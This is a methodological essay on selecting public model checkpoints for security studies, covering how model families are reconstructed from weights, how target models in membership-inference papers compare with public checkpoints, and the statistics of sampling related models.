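The simplest evidence of a family link is a tag in which the publisher names the parent model. Fewer than 30% of models have one, according to Horwitz and colleagues. The declared links are also skewed towards well-documented models. Laufer and colleagues found that nearly all models in known families have a model card, while missing cards are far more common among models with no known relatives. This is partly because publishers usually declare the parent in the card, so a poorly documented descendant looks like an unrelated model.

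Declared links can also point to models that are no longer on the Hub. Of 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 had disappeared. 3,038 references still pointed to one of them, a popular version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Declarations don't capture every relationship that matters, either. The language models Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are different sizes from the same series, but Laufer and colleagues had to treat them as unrelated because each is its own base model. For a security test they may well count as one family, since models trained with the same recipe can share weaknesses.

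When a checkpoint's parent model is undeclared, the weights provide evidence of it. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so parent and child remain similar weight by weight. This comparison doesn't work for two models trained separately from scratch, because their neurons may be in a different order. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the stored weights without changing the model's answers.

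Horwitz and colleagues use this similarity to reconstruct model families. They represent each model by the weights of 100 randomly chosen neurons, calculate the distance between every pair of models, and group models that are close together. Then they work out which models descend from which within each group. If two models are at distance zero, they are duplicates, and the researchers keep only one as a possible parent. They assume that quantized copies have no descendants, which was true of 99.41% of the copies in their data. They also assume that the parent is the model with the earlier upload date, which held for 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented pairs.

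Using distance alone can still identify the wrong parent. If a developer fine-tunes one base model ten times with slightly different settings, the ten results may be closer to each other than to their parent. If a developer instead saves one model ten times during a single training run, each version descends from the one before. Horwitz and colleagues tell these cases apart by comparing distances with upload times. They treat models with similar weights and similar upload times as successive versions, and link each to its nearest predecessor. Otherwise they link the model to the oldest of its close neighbours. For merged models they rely mainly on the model card, because common merging software records the parents there.

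In tests on three model families, the method identified the declared parent for 79% of models in a Qwen family, 80% in a Llama family and 85% in a Stable Diffusion family. An earlier method scored between 19% and 51%. The rule about quantized copies was especially important for the Llama family, where accuracy fell to 37% without it.

These figures come from models with declared parents. The method may do worse on undocumented models, and some declarations may be wrong. The method also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, because the new model's weights need not resemble the other model's. Horwitz and colleagues list this as an open problem.

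A tester choosing which checkpoints to test often doesn't need to know each one's exact parent. To avoid testing ten versions of the same model, she only needs to know that they belong to one family. Exact duplicates are even easier to find, because she can compare the weights directly.

Horwitz and colleagues also use family links to fill in missing information. In a family of 17,500 models based on Mistral-7B, only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models give truthful answers. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest relatives gave estimates with an average error of about 3 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. Such estimates can help a tester plan a sample, but they can't show whether an attack works equally well across a family, because they are based on the assumption that relatives are alike.

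### Collections that researchers generate themselves

A researcher can avoid most of these gaps by training the whole collection herself. Schürholt and colleagues (2022) did this in *Model Zoos*, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 50,360 systematically generated models with different combinations of training settings. Horwitz and colleagues note that most existing model data sets consist of models the researchers trained themselves.

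With such a collection, the researcher controls the settings and can be sure of the training records, but the mix of models reflects her plan rather than what people upload. Suppose she trains equal numbers of models at four learning rates, which control how much the weights change at each training step, and one of the rates is far too high. A quarter of her collection will be badly trained. A developer who tried the same four rates would probably publish the best model and delete the others. An attack that succeeds mainly on badly trained models would look more successful on the generated collection than on public checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the models in *Model Zoos* do not necessarily reflect those available online. Some developers, however, do upload every model from a series of trials.

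Weighting could correct the mix in principle, but the researcher would need the learning rates of public checkpoints, which publishers often leave out. She may do better to group her models by something she can also measure on public checkpoints, such as test accuracy or, where the training data are public, the overfitting gap.

### A record for one checkpoint

A June 2025 copy of the SecurityNet repository has an example of a fairly complete record, in a file by Zhang and colleagues. The file already had rows for individual models, although the repository's front page still listed the code and database as "coming soon". The table below takes the file's entries for one model, resnet1202_cifar100, which sorts small photographs into 100 classes, and adds other fields that an attack study needs.

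| Field | Why an attack study needs it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | To test membership inference and choose queries for model stealing | CIFAR-100, 50,000 images |
| Architecture and size | To choose shadow or surrogate models and estimate costs | ResNet-1202, 19.4 million parameters |
| Test accuracy | To check that the model runs correctly | 78.5% |
| Training accuracy | To calculate the overfitting gap | 99.95%, a gap of 21.4 points |
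| Paper behind the design | To compare designs by age or origin | CVPR 2016, four authors, USA |
| Download address and file hash | To make sure that others test the same weights | None |
| Image preparation | To avoid mistaking a set-up error for resistance to the attack | None |
| List of training records | To know which images are members | None |
| Training recipe | To train comparable models | None |
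| Parent model | To avoid counting relatives as separate evidence | None |
| Trainer, upload date and licence | To judge reliability, age and permitted uses | None |

A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If a publisher replaces the weights under the same name, the hash changes, so other researchers can see that they have a different model.

Even the fields with entries need checking. The file gives the training accuracy as 0.999525. On 50,000 images, that would mean 49,976.25 correct answers, which is impossible, but on 40,000 it means exactly 39,981. Zhang and colleagues therefore probably measured training accuracy on 40,000 of the images, and the other CIFAR-100 models in the file fit the same pattern. Using all 50,000 would hardly change the overfitting gap. For membership inference, however, it matters a great deal whether the model was trained on the other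 10,000. If it wasn't, anyone who labelled them as members would be scoring the attack against wrong labels.

Most checkpoints on the Hub come with less information than this. A tester can supply some of it herself by calculating the hash, noting the version she downloaded, counting the parameters and measuring accuracy on a labelled test set. She may also find a parent model by comparing weights, but she depends on the trainer for the training records and the recipe. If she gets no answer, she has to assume that the model learned only from the standard training set, and she should state that assumption next to her result.

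## Comparing the models in security papers with public checkpoints

Once a tester has described the public checkpoints that interest her, she can check whether the models in a published study resemble them. She can start with the data set, because test accuracy means little without it. An accuracy of 80% is poor for CIFAR-10 but above average for a public ImageNet-1k classifier. She can then compare the other properties in the table among models for the same data set.

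| Property | What to compare | Why a mismatch matters |
|---|---|---|
| Data set | Topic, number of classes, training images per class | An attack may depend on having few classes or little training data |
| Architecture and size | Type of network, number of parameters | An attack developed on small networks may fail on large ones |
| Test accuracy | The target's position among public checkpoints for the same data set | A weak model may respond to an attack in unusual ways |
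| Overfitting gap | Training accuracy and test accuracy separately | Membership inference often exploits the gap |
| Training recipe | Share of the data used, settings tried, special methods such as adversarial training | Two models with equal accuracy can still react differently |

The tester needs both training and test accuracy because two models with similar gaps can be very different. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) lists these figures for many of the targets in 13 attack papers. The CIFAR-100 target in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* classified 48% of its training images and 18% of its test images correctly, a gap of 30 points. A target from a 2024 paper scored 99.9% and 67.5%, a gap of 32.4 points. The first model had learned little, while the second had fitted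 nearly all its training images. ResNet-1202, the public CIFAR-100 model described earlier, scored 99.95% and 78.5%, so it is much more like the second target even though its gap is only 21.4 points.

The average accuracy of public checkpoints may not show whether any of them has accuracy close to a target model's. Suppose the public checkpoints for a data set average 75% accuracy and range from 60% to 85%. A target with 62% accuracy is well below average but similar to some public checkpoints, while a target with 45% is far below all of them.

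### Security models and benchmark models in SecurityNet

Zhang and colleagues compared SecurityNet's security models with its benchmark models. Most of the security models were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Most also have simple, popular architectures such as ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Only a few of the security papers report results on larger data sets such as ImageNet-1k.

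For the accuracy comparison, they kept only benchmark models with architectures similar to those of the security models, because a difference could otherwise have reflected the benchmark models' more modern designs. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the security models formed two clusters, one more accurate than the other, but both less accurate than the benchmark models. There were too few security models for ImageNet-1k to tell whether the same was true there.

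The overfitting gaps differed less. They were about the same for both classes of model on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k, and generally narrower for the security models on CIFAR-100. Since the typical security model in SecurityNet also has lower test accuracy than a comparable benchmark model, it must have lower training accuracy too.

Most of these security models come from research on adversarial examples. For membership inference and model stealing, Zhang and colleagues used the accuracies reported in well-known papers because researchers had not published their target models. The CIFAR-100 targets in those papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for SecurityNet's benchmark models. Some newer papers also had weak targets, including two CIFAR-10 models with 79% and 77% accuracy and a CIFAR-100 model with 20%.

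The average accuracy of the models in attack papers depends heavily on which papers one picks. Jebreel and colleagues give the test accuracy of ten CIFAR-100 targets, which range from 18% to 83% and average about 44%. Their selection shares only one paper with the selection that gave the 69.0% average. Both averages are well below 78.5%, so it seems fairly safe to say that attack papers use less accurate models on average, but not by how much. One of the ten targets was more accurate than the average benchmark model.

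### Poor tuning or adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues believe that the models in security papers are less accurate because researchers put little effort into tuning them. That is plausible, but many papers on adversarial examples also use adversarial training, a defence that by itself usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

In ordinary training, a developer looks for weights θ that make the average loss L as small as possible on training images x with correct labels y. In adversarial training, she minimises the loss on the most damaging alteration δ of each image, up to a size limit ε:

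ordinary training: minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x, y)

adversarial training: minimise over θ the average of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ no larger than ε]

At each step, the training program runs an attack to find a damaging alteration to an image, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. Because the model has to give the same answer for every slightly altered version of an image, it cannot rely on faint patterns that help with ordinary photographs but that an attacker could easily reverse. Better tuning may reduce the resulting loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs but will not necessarily remove it.

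One of the two papers that Zhang and colleagues cite as examples of limited tuning is about adversarial training. If its models are less accurate than benchmark models, the cause could be limited tuning, adversarial training, or both. The lower training accuracy of security models doesn't show which, because adversarial training makes the training images harder to fit and poorly chosen settings can also lower training accuracy.

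Papers on adversarial examples often need ordinary models to attack as well as hardened ones to defend, which may explain the two clusters. If the more accurate cluster consists mostly of ordinary models and the other mostly of hardened ones, the accuracy lost to adversarial training would account for much of the distance between them. Poor tuning might then explain only the smaller distance between the more accurate cluster and the benchmark models. SecurityNet's codebook has no field for adversarial training, so for now this is a guess.

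Someone could check this without training any models. They would look up each security model's training method in the original paper, then compare the accuracy of the ordinarily trained models with that of benchmark models of the same architecture. If both groups were equally accurate, poor tuning could hardly be the main cause. Where a paper doesn't describe the training, they could run a strong white-box attack on the model. An adversarially trained model should keep a fair share of its accuracy on images altered within the limit used in training, while an ordinarily trained one should lose nearly all of it. This test is less reliable than a paper's own description, because some other defences also make attacks fail.

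Even that comparison could be misleading if researchers who harden their models also tune them less. To separate the two effects, a tester could train one architecture on one data set in four ways, with and without hardening and with more or less tuning, and repeat each several times to average out random variation. The accuracies below are invented.

| | One standard set of settings | Thorough search for good settings |
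|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 95% |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 84% |

In this example, a hardened model with standard settings is 17 points less accurate than a well-tuned ordinary model. Tuning it would recover only 6 of those points, because adversarial training causes the other 11. The tester would also have to decide what the search should optimise. Developers of hardened models usually care most about accuracy on altered images, and the best settings for that may not be the best for ordinary photographs.

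If the models are less accurate because researchers tuned them poorly, researchers can follow the advice of Zhang and colleagues to train their targets to high accuracy or use benchmark models instead. If adversarial training lowered the accuracy, the models may be good examples of hardened classifiers, but it would be a mistake to generalise from them to ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the level of training is the main reason model stealing and membership inference behave differently on the less accurate cluster, but the same doubt about the cause applies to that finding.

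Adversarial training is less likely to explain the weak target models in papers on membership inference and model stealing. Besides poor tuning, the main possible explanation there is that researchers hold back part of the data, often to train shadow models. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so training a target on half the data leaves only 250 per class. A tester could measure this effect by training the same architecture with the same settings on half the data and then on all of it.

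### Targets in membership inference papers

Jebreel and colleagues examined target models as part of a review of whether membership inference is a real threat to privacy. They reviewed 13 attacks from leading venues, chosen largely because they are often cited. Most of the papers tested their attack on several data sets, giving 61 attack and data set pairs. Two of the review's five conditions concern the target model. The others concern the sensitivity of the data, the reliability of the attack and the computing power it needs.

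The first condition is an overfitting gap of at most 10 percentage points. Jebreel and colleagues reason that developers try to avoid overfitting in models they deploy, and that an attack on a badly overfitted model is too easy. The second condition is a test accuracy no more than 5% below the best known result for the data set, because a company is unlikely to deploy a model if much better ones are available.

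| Condition | Pairs with enough information | Pairs that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting gap of at most 10 points | 37 | 10 (27%) |
| Accuracy within 5% of the best known | 50 | 12 (24%) |
| Both | 37 | 7 (19%) |

All seven pairs that met both conditions involve easy data sets. Three use Adult (census records for predicting income), three use MNIST (handwritten digits), and one uses a small breast cancer data set. No target for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1k met both conditions.

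The papers did not report enough to calculate the gap for 24 of the 61 pairs, but the missing figures could not change the main finding. The test accuracy is known for 13 of these pairs, and only two of those were close enough to the best result. The other 11 have no test accuracy and could all have met both conditions. At most 20 of the 61 pairs could therefore have passed, so at least two thirds failed.

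Jebreel and colleagues partly blame reserving data, often half of it, for shadow models. Unlike public checkpoints, many of these targets fit their training images almost perfectly but do much worse on new ones. The adversarial-example models in SecurityNet instead do somewhat worse than public checkpoints on both training and new images.

The attacked models have become more accurate over time, at least on CIFAR-10. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model with a test accuracy of 60%. The target in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* reached 90%, and one from 2024 reached 92.4%. Both newer models met the condition on overfitting, the first with a gap of exactly 10 points. Neither met the condition on accuracy, because the best known accuracy is 99.5%.

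### Best known accuracy as a yardstick

Jebreel and colleagues describe their thresholds as deliberately permissive and argue that nobody could reasonably call a model competitive if it failed the accuracy test. The average public checkpoint in SecurityNet would fail it. For CIFAR-100, the best known accuracy is 96.08%, so a model needs about 91.3% to pass, but the SecurityNet models average 78.5%. For ImageNet-1k, a model needs about 90.2%, and the SecurityNet models average 73.1%.

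The condition on overfitting also excludes some public checkpoints. ResNet-1202's gap of 21.4 points is more than twice the limit. Zhang and colleagues found that even carefully tuned benchmark models for CIFAR-100 and the bird data set CUB-200-2011 had wider gaps than models for simpler data sets. Typical public checkpoints for CIFAR-100 could therefore fail both conditions.

Public checkpoints are not necessarily deployed, and companies may use more accurate models than the average upload. But companies also care about speed, memory and cost. Record-setting image classifiers are often very large, and their developers may have pretrained them on many more images than the data set contains. A firm that wants to sort photographs on a phone may reasonably accept lower accuracy from a smaller model. If it trained the model on its own photographs, there is no published record to compare it with.

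The best results used for comparison also come from different years and kinds of paper. Jebreel and colleagues compare attack papers from as early as 2017 with the best results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from 2021 and for ImageNet-1k from 2025, which nobody could have matched at the time. For three data sets of shopping, hospital and location records, which account for 16 of the 61 pairs, the best results come from other papers on membership inference. The best result for the hospital data is the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' own target model, so that model passed with a difference of zero. Four of the 12 pairs that passed the accuracy test are on these three data sets.

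A fixed margin is also much stricter on some data sets than on others. On CIFAR-10, a model that just passes makes about 5.5 errors per 100 images, eleven times as many as the record holder. On the hospital data, where the record accuracy is 57%, a model that just passes makes about 46 errors per 100 predictions, compared with the record holder's 43.

The review defines the margin as 5% of the best accuracy, but the count of 12 pairs fits a margin of five percentage points. Under the stated definition, only nine pairs qualify, because two targets for the hospital data and one for the location data no longer do. The seven pairs that met both conditions are unaffected.

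It would be better to judge external validity against the average accuracy of public checkpoints for the same data set, weighted by use. SecurityNet's unweighted averages are a rough substitute. If a target had to come within five points of the benchmark average, only one of the ten CIFAR-100 targets with known accuracy would pass, and none of the four ImageNet-1k targets would. The ImageNet-1k targets are 27 to 36 points below the record but only about 6 to 15 points below the average benchmark model. Jebreel and colleagues are therefore right that most targets in these papers are unusually weak, but comparing them with records makes them look much further from ordinary public models than they are.

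### Wider surveys of security research

Apruzzese and colleagues cover more of the field in their survey of 88 papers, but they count types of experiment and do not compare the accuracy of models. Besides the heavy use of benchmarks and images, they found that 89% of the papers tested only neural networks and 52% studied attacks that cause misclassification when the model is in use. Only 5% tested on malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% experimented on real machine learning systems.

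Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each of these papers may be correct on its own, and that the blind spots arise because so many researchers make similar choices. If ten teams report that an attack works on small CIFAR-10 classifiers, their agreement is not evidence that it works on larger classifiers or other data. Only 51% of the papers came with public source code, so readers who want to compare training recipes must rely on the written descriptions in the rest.

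Language models raise the same problem in a different form, because researchers often test models that someone else trained but draw conclusions about other models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half concern the security of the models themselves, and the rest use language models for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities in software. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine common pitfalls and then discussed their disagreements. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of those the reviewers found.

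One of the nine, the "surrogate fallacy", means drawing conclusions from models that do not represent the ones people use. It appeared in more than 20% of the papers. For example, a researcher might test an open Llama model and conclude that OpenAI's commercial GPT models have the same weakness. Evertz and colleagues argue that researchers generally cannot extend a claim to another model size or family without testing it there.

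The 20% figure measures unsupported conclusions, so it excludes papers that test a single unusual model and limit their claims to that model. The share of papers with unrepresentative models could therefore be higher. Another pitfall, also present in more than 20% of the papers, is failing to identify the exact model. A name such as ChatGPT can refer to several versions, and copies of an open model can differ in quantization. If a paper gives only the name, a reader cannot tell which checkpoint to compare with the public ones.

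## Selecting checkpoints and drawing conclusions from them

If a tester can attack only 60 checkpoints, how she selects them determines which of the five claims set out earlier she can make. The precision of those claims depends more on how many model families the checkpoints come from than on how many checkpoints she tests.

### Five ways to select checkpoints

Laboratories most often choose models for convenience, taking ones they have used before or that run in their existing code. This is enough to show that some model is vulnerable or that a defence does not protect every model, but not to estimate an average across publicly available checkpoints, because nobody knows how the chosen models differ from the rest.

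Selecting the most downloaded checkpoints suits questions about use. Suppose the top 50 account for 70% of all downloads, and the attack succeeds on checkpoints that account for 56% of all downloads. The other 30% is untested, so the success rate weighted by downloads lies between 56% and 86%, which is more than half even if the attack fails on every untested checkpoint.

In a simple random sample, every checkpoint in the sampling frame has the same chance of selection. With 100 checkpoints, an estimated share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Some of the 100 will not load or will be too large for the tester's hardware. If she replaces them, her results describe only models she could run, and she should report how many she replaced.

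A stratified sample divides checkpoints into groups, such as those with narrow, medium and wide overfitting gaps, and draws at random within each group. The results are then combined using the weighted average described earlier. This guarantees that small groups appear and usually gives a more precise average. The most efficient plan makes the number of tests in each group proportional to w·√(s(1 − s)), where w is the group's weight and s is a rough guess at its success rate. In the earlier invented example of membership inference, estimating the average over uploads with 100 tests would take about 10 checkpoints with wide gaps, 25 with medium gaps and 65 with narrow gaps. Estimating the average over downloads would take roughly 45 wide, 45 medium and 10 narrow.

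The remaining method groups similar models into clusters and tests one representative of each. A common algorithm for this is k-medoids, where k is the number of representatives and a medoid is the most central member of a cluster. One simple version works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of models, for example the difference in their overfitting gaps or in their answers to the same questions.
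2. Pick any k models as provisional medoids.
3. Assign every other model to its nearest medoid.
4. In each cluster, find the member with the smallest total distance to the other members, and make it the new medoid.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

For example, six models might have overfitting gaps of 2, 3, 5, 18, 20 and 25 points. If the algorithm starts with the models at 2 and 3 as medoids, the model at 2 is alone in its cluster and the other five form the second. There, the model at 18 has the smallest total distance to the others (37), so it replaces the model at 3 as medoid. The models at 2, 3 and 5 now form one cluster, and those at 18, 20 and 25 form the other. The new medoids are the models at 3 and 20, and another round changes nothing. Because a poor start can lead to a poor result, users normally run the algorithm several times and keep the solution with the smallest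 total distance.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used k-medoids to choose a few language models on which to develop jailbreak defences for 82 models. A medoid is a real model that the tester can run, whereas the average of a cluster may not match any existing checkpoint.

Testing one central model from each cluster covers a lot of variety with few tests, but it doesn't show how much results vary within a cluster. A central model is also unlikely to show a rare failure. To estimate an average, the tester can use the clusters as strata and draw two or more models at random from each.

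| Selection | Some model is vulnerable | Most models are, or the average is x | Attack A beats attack B | A defence protects every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Yes | No | Only on the models tested | Can only refute it |
| Most downloaded | Yes, including models in wide use | Within limits, if weighted by downloads | On popular models | Can only refute it |
| Random | Yes, if the sample includes one | Yes, with a margin of error | Yes | Can refute it or limit the failure rate |
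| Stratified | Yes, if the sample includes one | Yes, after weighting | Yes, also within each group | Can refute it or limit the failure rate |
| Cluster representatives | Yes, if one of them is | Only if each cluster behaves like its representative | Under the same assumption | Can only refute it |

When comparing two attacks, the tester should analyse the difference between them on each checkpoint. A model that resists every attack then lowers both scores and has little effect on the comparison.

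### Why related checkpoints are not independent evidence

An attack that succeeds on a base model will often also succeed on a lightly fine-tuned copy, because most of the weights are nearly the same. The tester learns something from the second success, but less than from a success on an unrelated model.

The design effect measures how much she loses. If every family in the sample contributes m checkpoints, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two checkpoints from the same family, then:

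design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of checkpoints / design effect

If 60 checkpoints come from 12 families of five, with a within-family correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 60 checkpoints then give about as much information about the average as 18 independent ones (60/3.4). The equivalent number would be 60 if the correlation were 0, and 12, one per family, if it were 1.

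Testing more checkpoints from the same families hardly helps. With 50 checkpoints from each of the 12 families, the tester would run 600 tests and have an effective sample size just under 20. Testing one checkpoint from each of 60 families would give an effective sample size of 60.

Uneven family sizes make the average even less precise. If 49 of the 60 checkpoints descend from one popular base model and the other 11 are unrelated, the plain average is about as precise as an average over two or three independent models. Averaging within each family first, then across families, raises the equivalent number of independent models to about 12, but the result describes the average family rather than the average checkpoint.

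Large groups of related responses can greatly reduce precision even when the correlation within them is weak. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, is an example. The researchers collected 8,830 responses by putting the same 350 prompts to eight model variants under three conditions, so each prompt accounted for about 25 responses. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but the design effect was 5.15. The effective sample size was therefore about 1,716, and the published confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

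The tester also has to decide what counts as a family, and researchers differ on this. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) puts Google's Gemini and Gemma models in separate families, while *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats all of Google's models as one family.

Separate families may not be independent either. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, and the paper estimates that the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. That estimate shouldn't be applied to attack success rates, since the correlation between families may come largely from questions that are hard for every model. But developers copy each other's data and training methods, so treating families as independent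 is probably optimistic.

The design effect matters when the tester picks families first and then several members of each, or when she wants to generalize to families she has not tested. It doesn't apply to a simple random sample from the whole Hugging Face Hub if her conclusions cover only the models on the Hub now. Even if ten of her 60 checkpoints descend from the same model, the usual margin of error for 60 holds, because the Hub contains many related models. That margin would be too narrow for a claim about next year's models.

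### What zero failures can exclude

Even if a defence holds on all 60 checkpoints, its failure rate in the target population could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Higher failure rates would produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so the tester can exclude them with 95% confidence.

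She can exclude failure rates above 5% with 60 independent checkpoints, but only rates above about 17% with 18. If her checkpoints are the 12 families of five, the limit of about 17% is more appropriate.

This use of an effective sample size is approximate because the design effect describes the precision of an average, whereas the chance of seeing no failures depends on exactly how failures cluster. The tester also can't estimate the correlation from 60 identical results, so she has to take it from another study or assume it. In the worst case, where each family either holds or fails as a whole, she has 12 independent tests and can exclude only failure rates above 25%.

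Even the best of these limits allows many failures. If the 60 were a random sample of the nearly 3 million models on the Hub, the defence could fail on just under 5% of them, or almost 150,000 models.

### A model with random effects for family and checkpoint

When the results vary, the tester can estimate the correlation from her own data. The usual tool is a random-effects model, which splits each result into three parts:

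success rate of checkpoint j in family i = μ + fᵢ + cᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over the population of families, fᵢ is the amount by which family i differs from that average, and cᵢⱼ is the amount by which checkpoint j differs from its family's average. The effects are "random" because the analysis treats the tested families as a sample from a larger population. The within-family correlation is the variance of f divided by the sum of the variances of f and c.

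Psychologists have faced the same problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces it to Clark, who described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Researchers would test people on one list of words and draw conclusions about language in general, although they had analysed the results as if those words were the only ones of interest.

Treating models as fixed effects is appropriate when a study is only about the models it lists. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the models as fixed and the questions as random, which suits a buyer choosing among five products. Adding questions makes that comparison more precise but gives no information about a sixth product.

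The following success rates are invented.

| Family | Three checkpoints | Family average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 37%, 40%, 43% | 40% |
| B | 42%, 47%, 49% | 46% |
| C | 44%, 47%, 53% | 48% |
| D | 48%, 54%, 54% | 52% |
| E | 49%, 54%, 59% | 54% |
| F | 56%, 60%, 64% | 60% |

The overall average is 50%. A tester who treated the 18 checkpoints as independent would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 54%.

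To account for the families, she works with the six family averages. Their variance is 48, so the standard error of the overall average is √(48/6), or 2.8 points. With only six families, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is therefore 50 ± 7.3, or about 43% to 57%, which is a range of plausible values for the average over all families.

Someone about to deploy one more checkpoint from a new family needs a prediction interval, which covers the result for that single checkpoint. The variance within families is 16. Each family average is based on three checkpoints, so 16/3 of the variance of 48 comes from differences within families, and the other 42.7 reflects real differences between them. The uncertainty about the new checkpoint combines the variance between families, the variance within a family and the squared standard error of the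 average:

prediction interval = 50 ± 2.57 × √(42.7 + 16 + 8) = 50 ± 21

The next checkpoint's success rate could thus plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%. If the checkpoint came from family F, which the tester already knows to be vulnerable, the range would narrow to roughly 49% to 69%.

With hundreds of families, the confidence interval would shrink almost to a point, but the prediction interval would settle at about 35% to 65% because models would still differ from one another. A paper that reports "50%, with a margin of 1 point" may therefore be right about the average but of little use to someone with one particular model.

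These calculations assume that the tester sampled the families at random and that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. The second assumption fails for success rates near 0% or 100%, where analysts usually work with log-odds instead. If the tester tried the attack only a few times on each checkpoint, chance variation in those attempts inflates the variance within families.

### How many families are enough

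Variation between families is the hardest quantity to estimate, because each family provides only one observation of it. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that almost all the variation in data on 17 language models lay between families, but the 95% interval for that share ran from 0.29 to 0.98. The share is not quite the same as ρ, but if ρ were as uncertain in the example of 12 families of five, the 60 checkpoints could be equivalent to anywhere from 12 to 28 independent ones.

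*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests having about 20 models before estimating the variance between models, though it notes that no single cut-off works for every study. With fewer than five independent models, it advises researchers to describe the results without generalising beyond the models tested. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treated six language models as a random sample in a reanalysis and warned that the estimated variance between them was very imprecise. When checkpoints are related, the number to compare with these thresholds is closer to the number of model families than to the number of checkpoints.

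In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested six public text-to-speech checkpoints from three architectures. Such models often lose count when a text repeats a word many times. The researchers paired each repetitive sentence with a control of equal length without immediate repeats. At six or more repetitions, the models got the controls exactly right more often than the repetitive sentences, by an average of 76.7 percentage points (confidence interval 68.4 to 84.4).

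Their random-effects model predicted a gap of 65.3 points for an architecture outside the sample, with an interval from 5.9 to 93.3. They made this prediction before running a fourth architecture, which had a gap of 64.4. The prediction was close, but any gap between about 6 and 93 points would have fallen inside the interval, so one success is weak evidence that the interval has the right width.

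The width also depended on what the researchers assumed in advance about differences between families. A tighter assumption gave an interval of 26.6 to 90.9, and a much looser one gave −1.6 to 96.1, which includes the possibility of no gap. Borodin and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect generalises but its size does not. That seems fair for the size, but the evidence for the direction is weaker than it looks from six out of six checkpoints agreeing. If the effect were equally likely to go either way, six independent checkpoints would all agree about 3% of the time, but three independent families would do so 25% of the time.

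Their data also show that the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data and recalculates the average, can give too narrow an interval when there are few families. Redrawing the three families gave an interval of 71.1 to 78.9, narrower than the one based on six checkpoints. Those limits are the lowest and highest of the three family averages, and no redraw can produce an average outside that range. A standard calculation on the same three averages gave 65.6 to 85.2.

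Sometimes checkpoints belong to several overlapping groups. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) audits 263 released checkpoints, most of them from attempts to make a model forget part of its training data. The main release supplied them as grids of three procedures, five amounts of removed data and five random seeds. For two types of unlearning method, the verdict was the same in 29 of 30 analyses. For another type, it depended on how the checkpoints were grouped, for example by procedure or by seed. A tester whose verdict depends on the grouping should report the result under each reasonable one.

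### Leaving out a whole family

The most direct check on a claim about new families is to leave out each existing family in turn and predict its results from the others. The tester tunes the attack and fits any statistical model without using any member of the left-out family, then compares the predictions with the actual results.

Leaving out one checkpoint at a time is not enough to test whether a result holds for a new model family. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of language models from their factual knowledge and checks the method on 93 open models, leaving out one at a time. When Llama 3.1-70B was left out, the fit still included the closely related Llama 3.3-70B. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, but that figure is a better guide to accuracy on new models with tested relatives than on a new family.

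*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which uses a model's scores on a few benchmarks to predict its scores on others, reports that predictions were less accurate on most collections of results when a whole family was left out of the fitting. Accuracy also varied widely between families. On one benchmark collection, the method explained 87% of the variation in scores for one family and 32% for another, so a tester should report each family separately. The researchers identified families by model name, so some fine-tuned relatives with uninformative names remained among the models used for fitting, which they note made the loss of accuracy look smaller than it was.

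A ranking of methods can hold up better than the predictions themselves. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. When the researchers left out five model families in turn, the same method still performed best, although others came close. Similarly, a tester might be able to show that attack A beats attack B on new families even if she can't predict how often either will succeed.

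The missing family must also play no part in developing the attack. *M-GATE* built its grammar test from items that had tricked a panel of five models, and later checked whether this was unfair to other models from the same families. It rescored each family on items chosen without using that family's panel member. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Meta's models scored 0.12 higher, and DeepSeek's and xAI's scored 0.07 higher. The effect remained when the panel member itself was excluded from the average. An attack tuned on one Llama checkpoint may likewise work unusually well on other Llama checkpoints.

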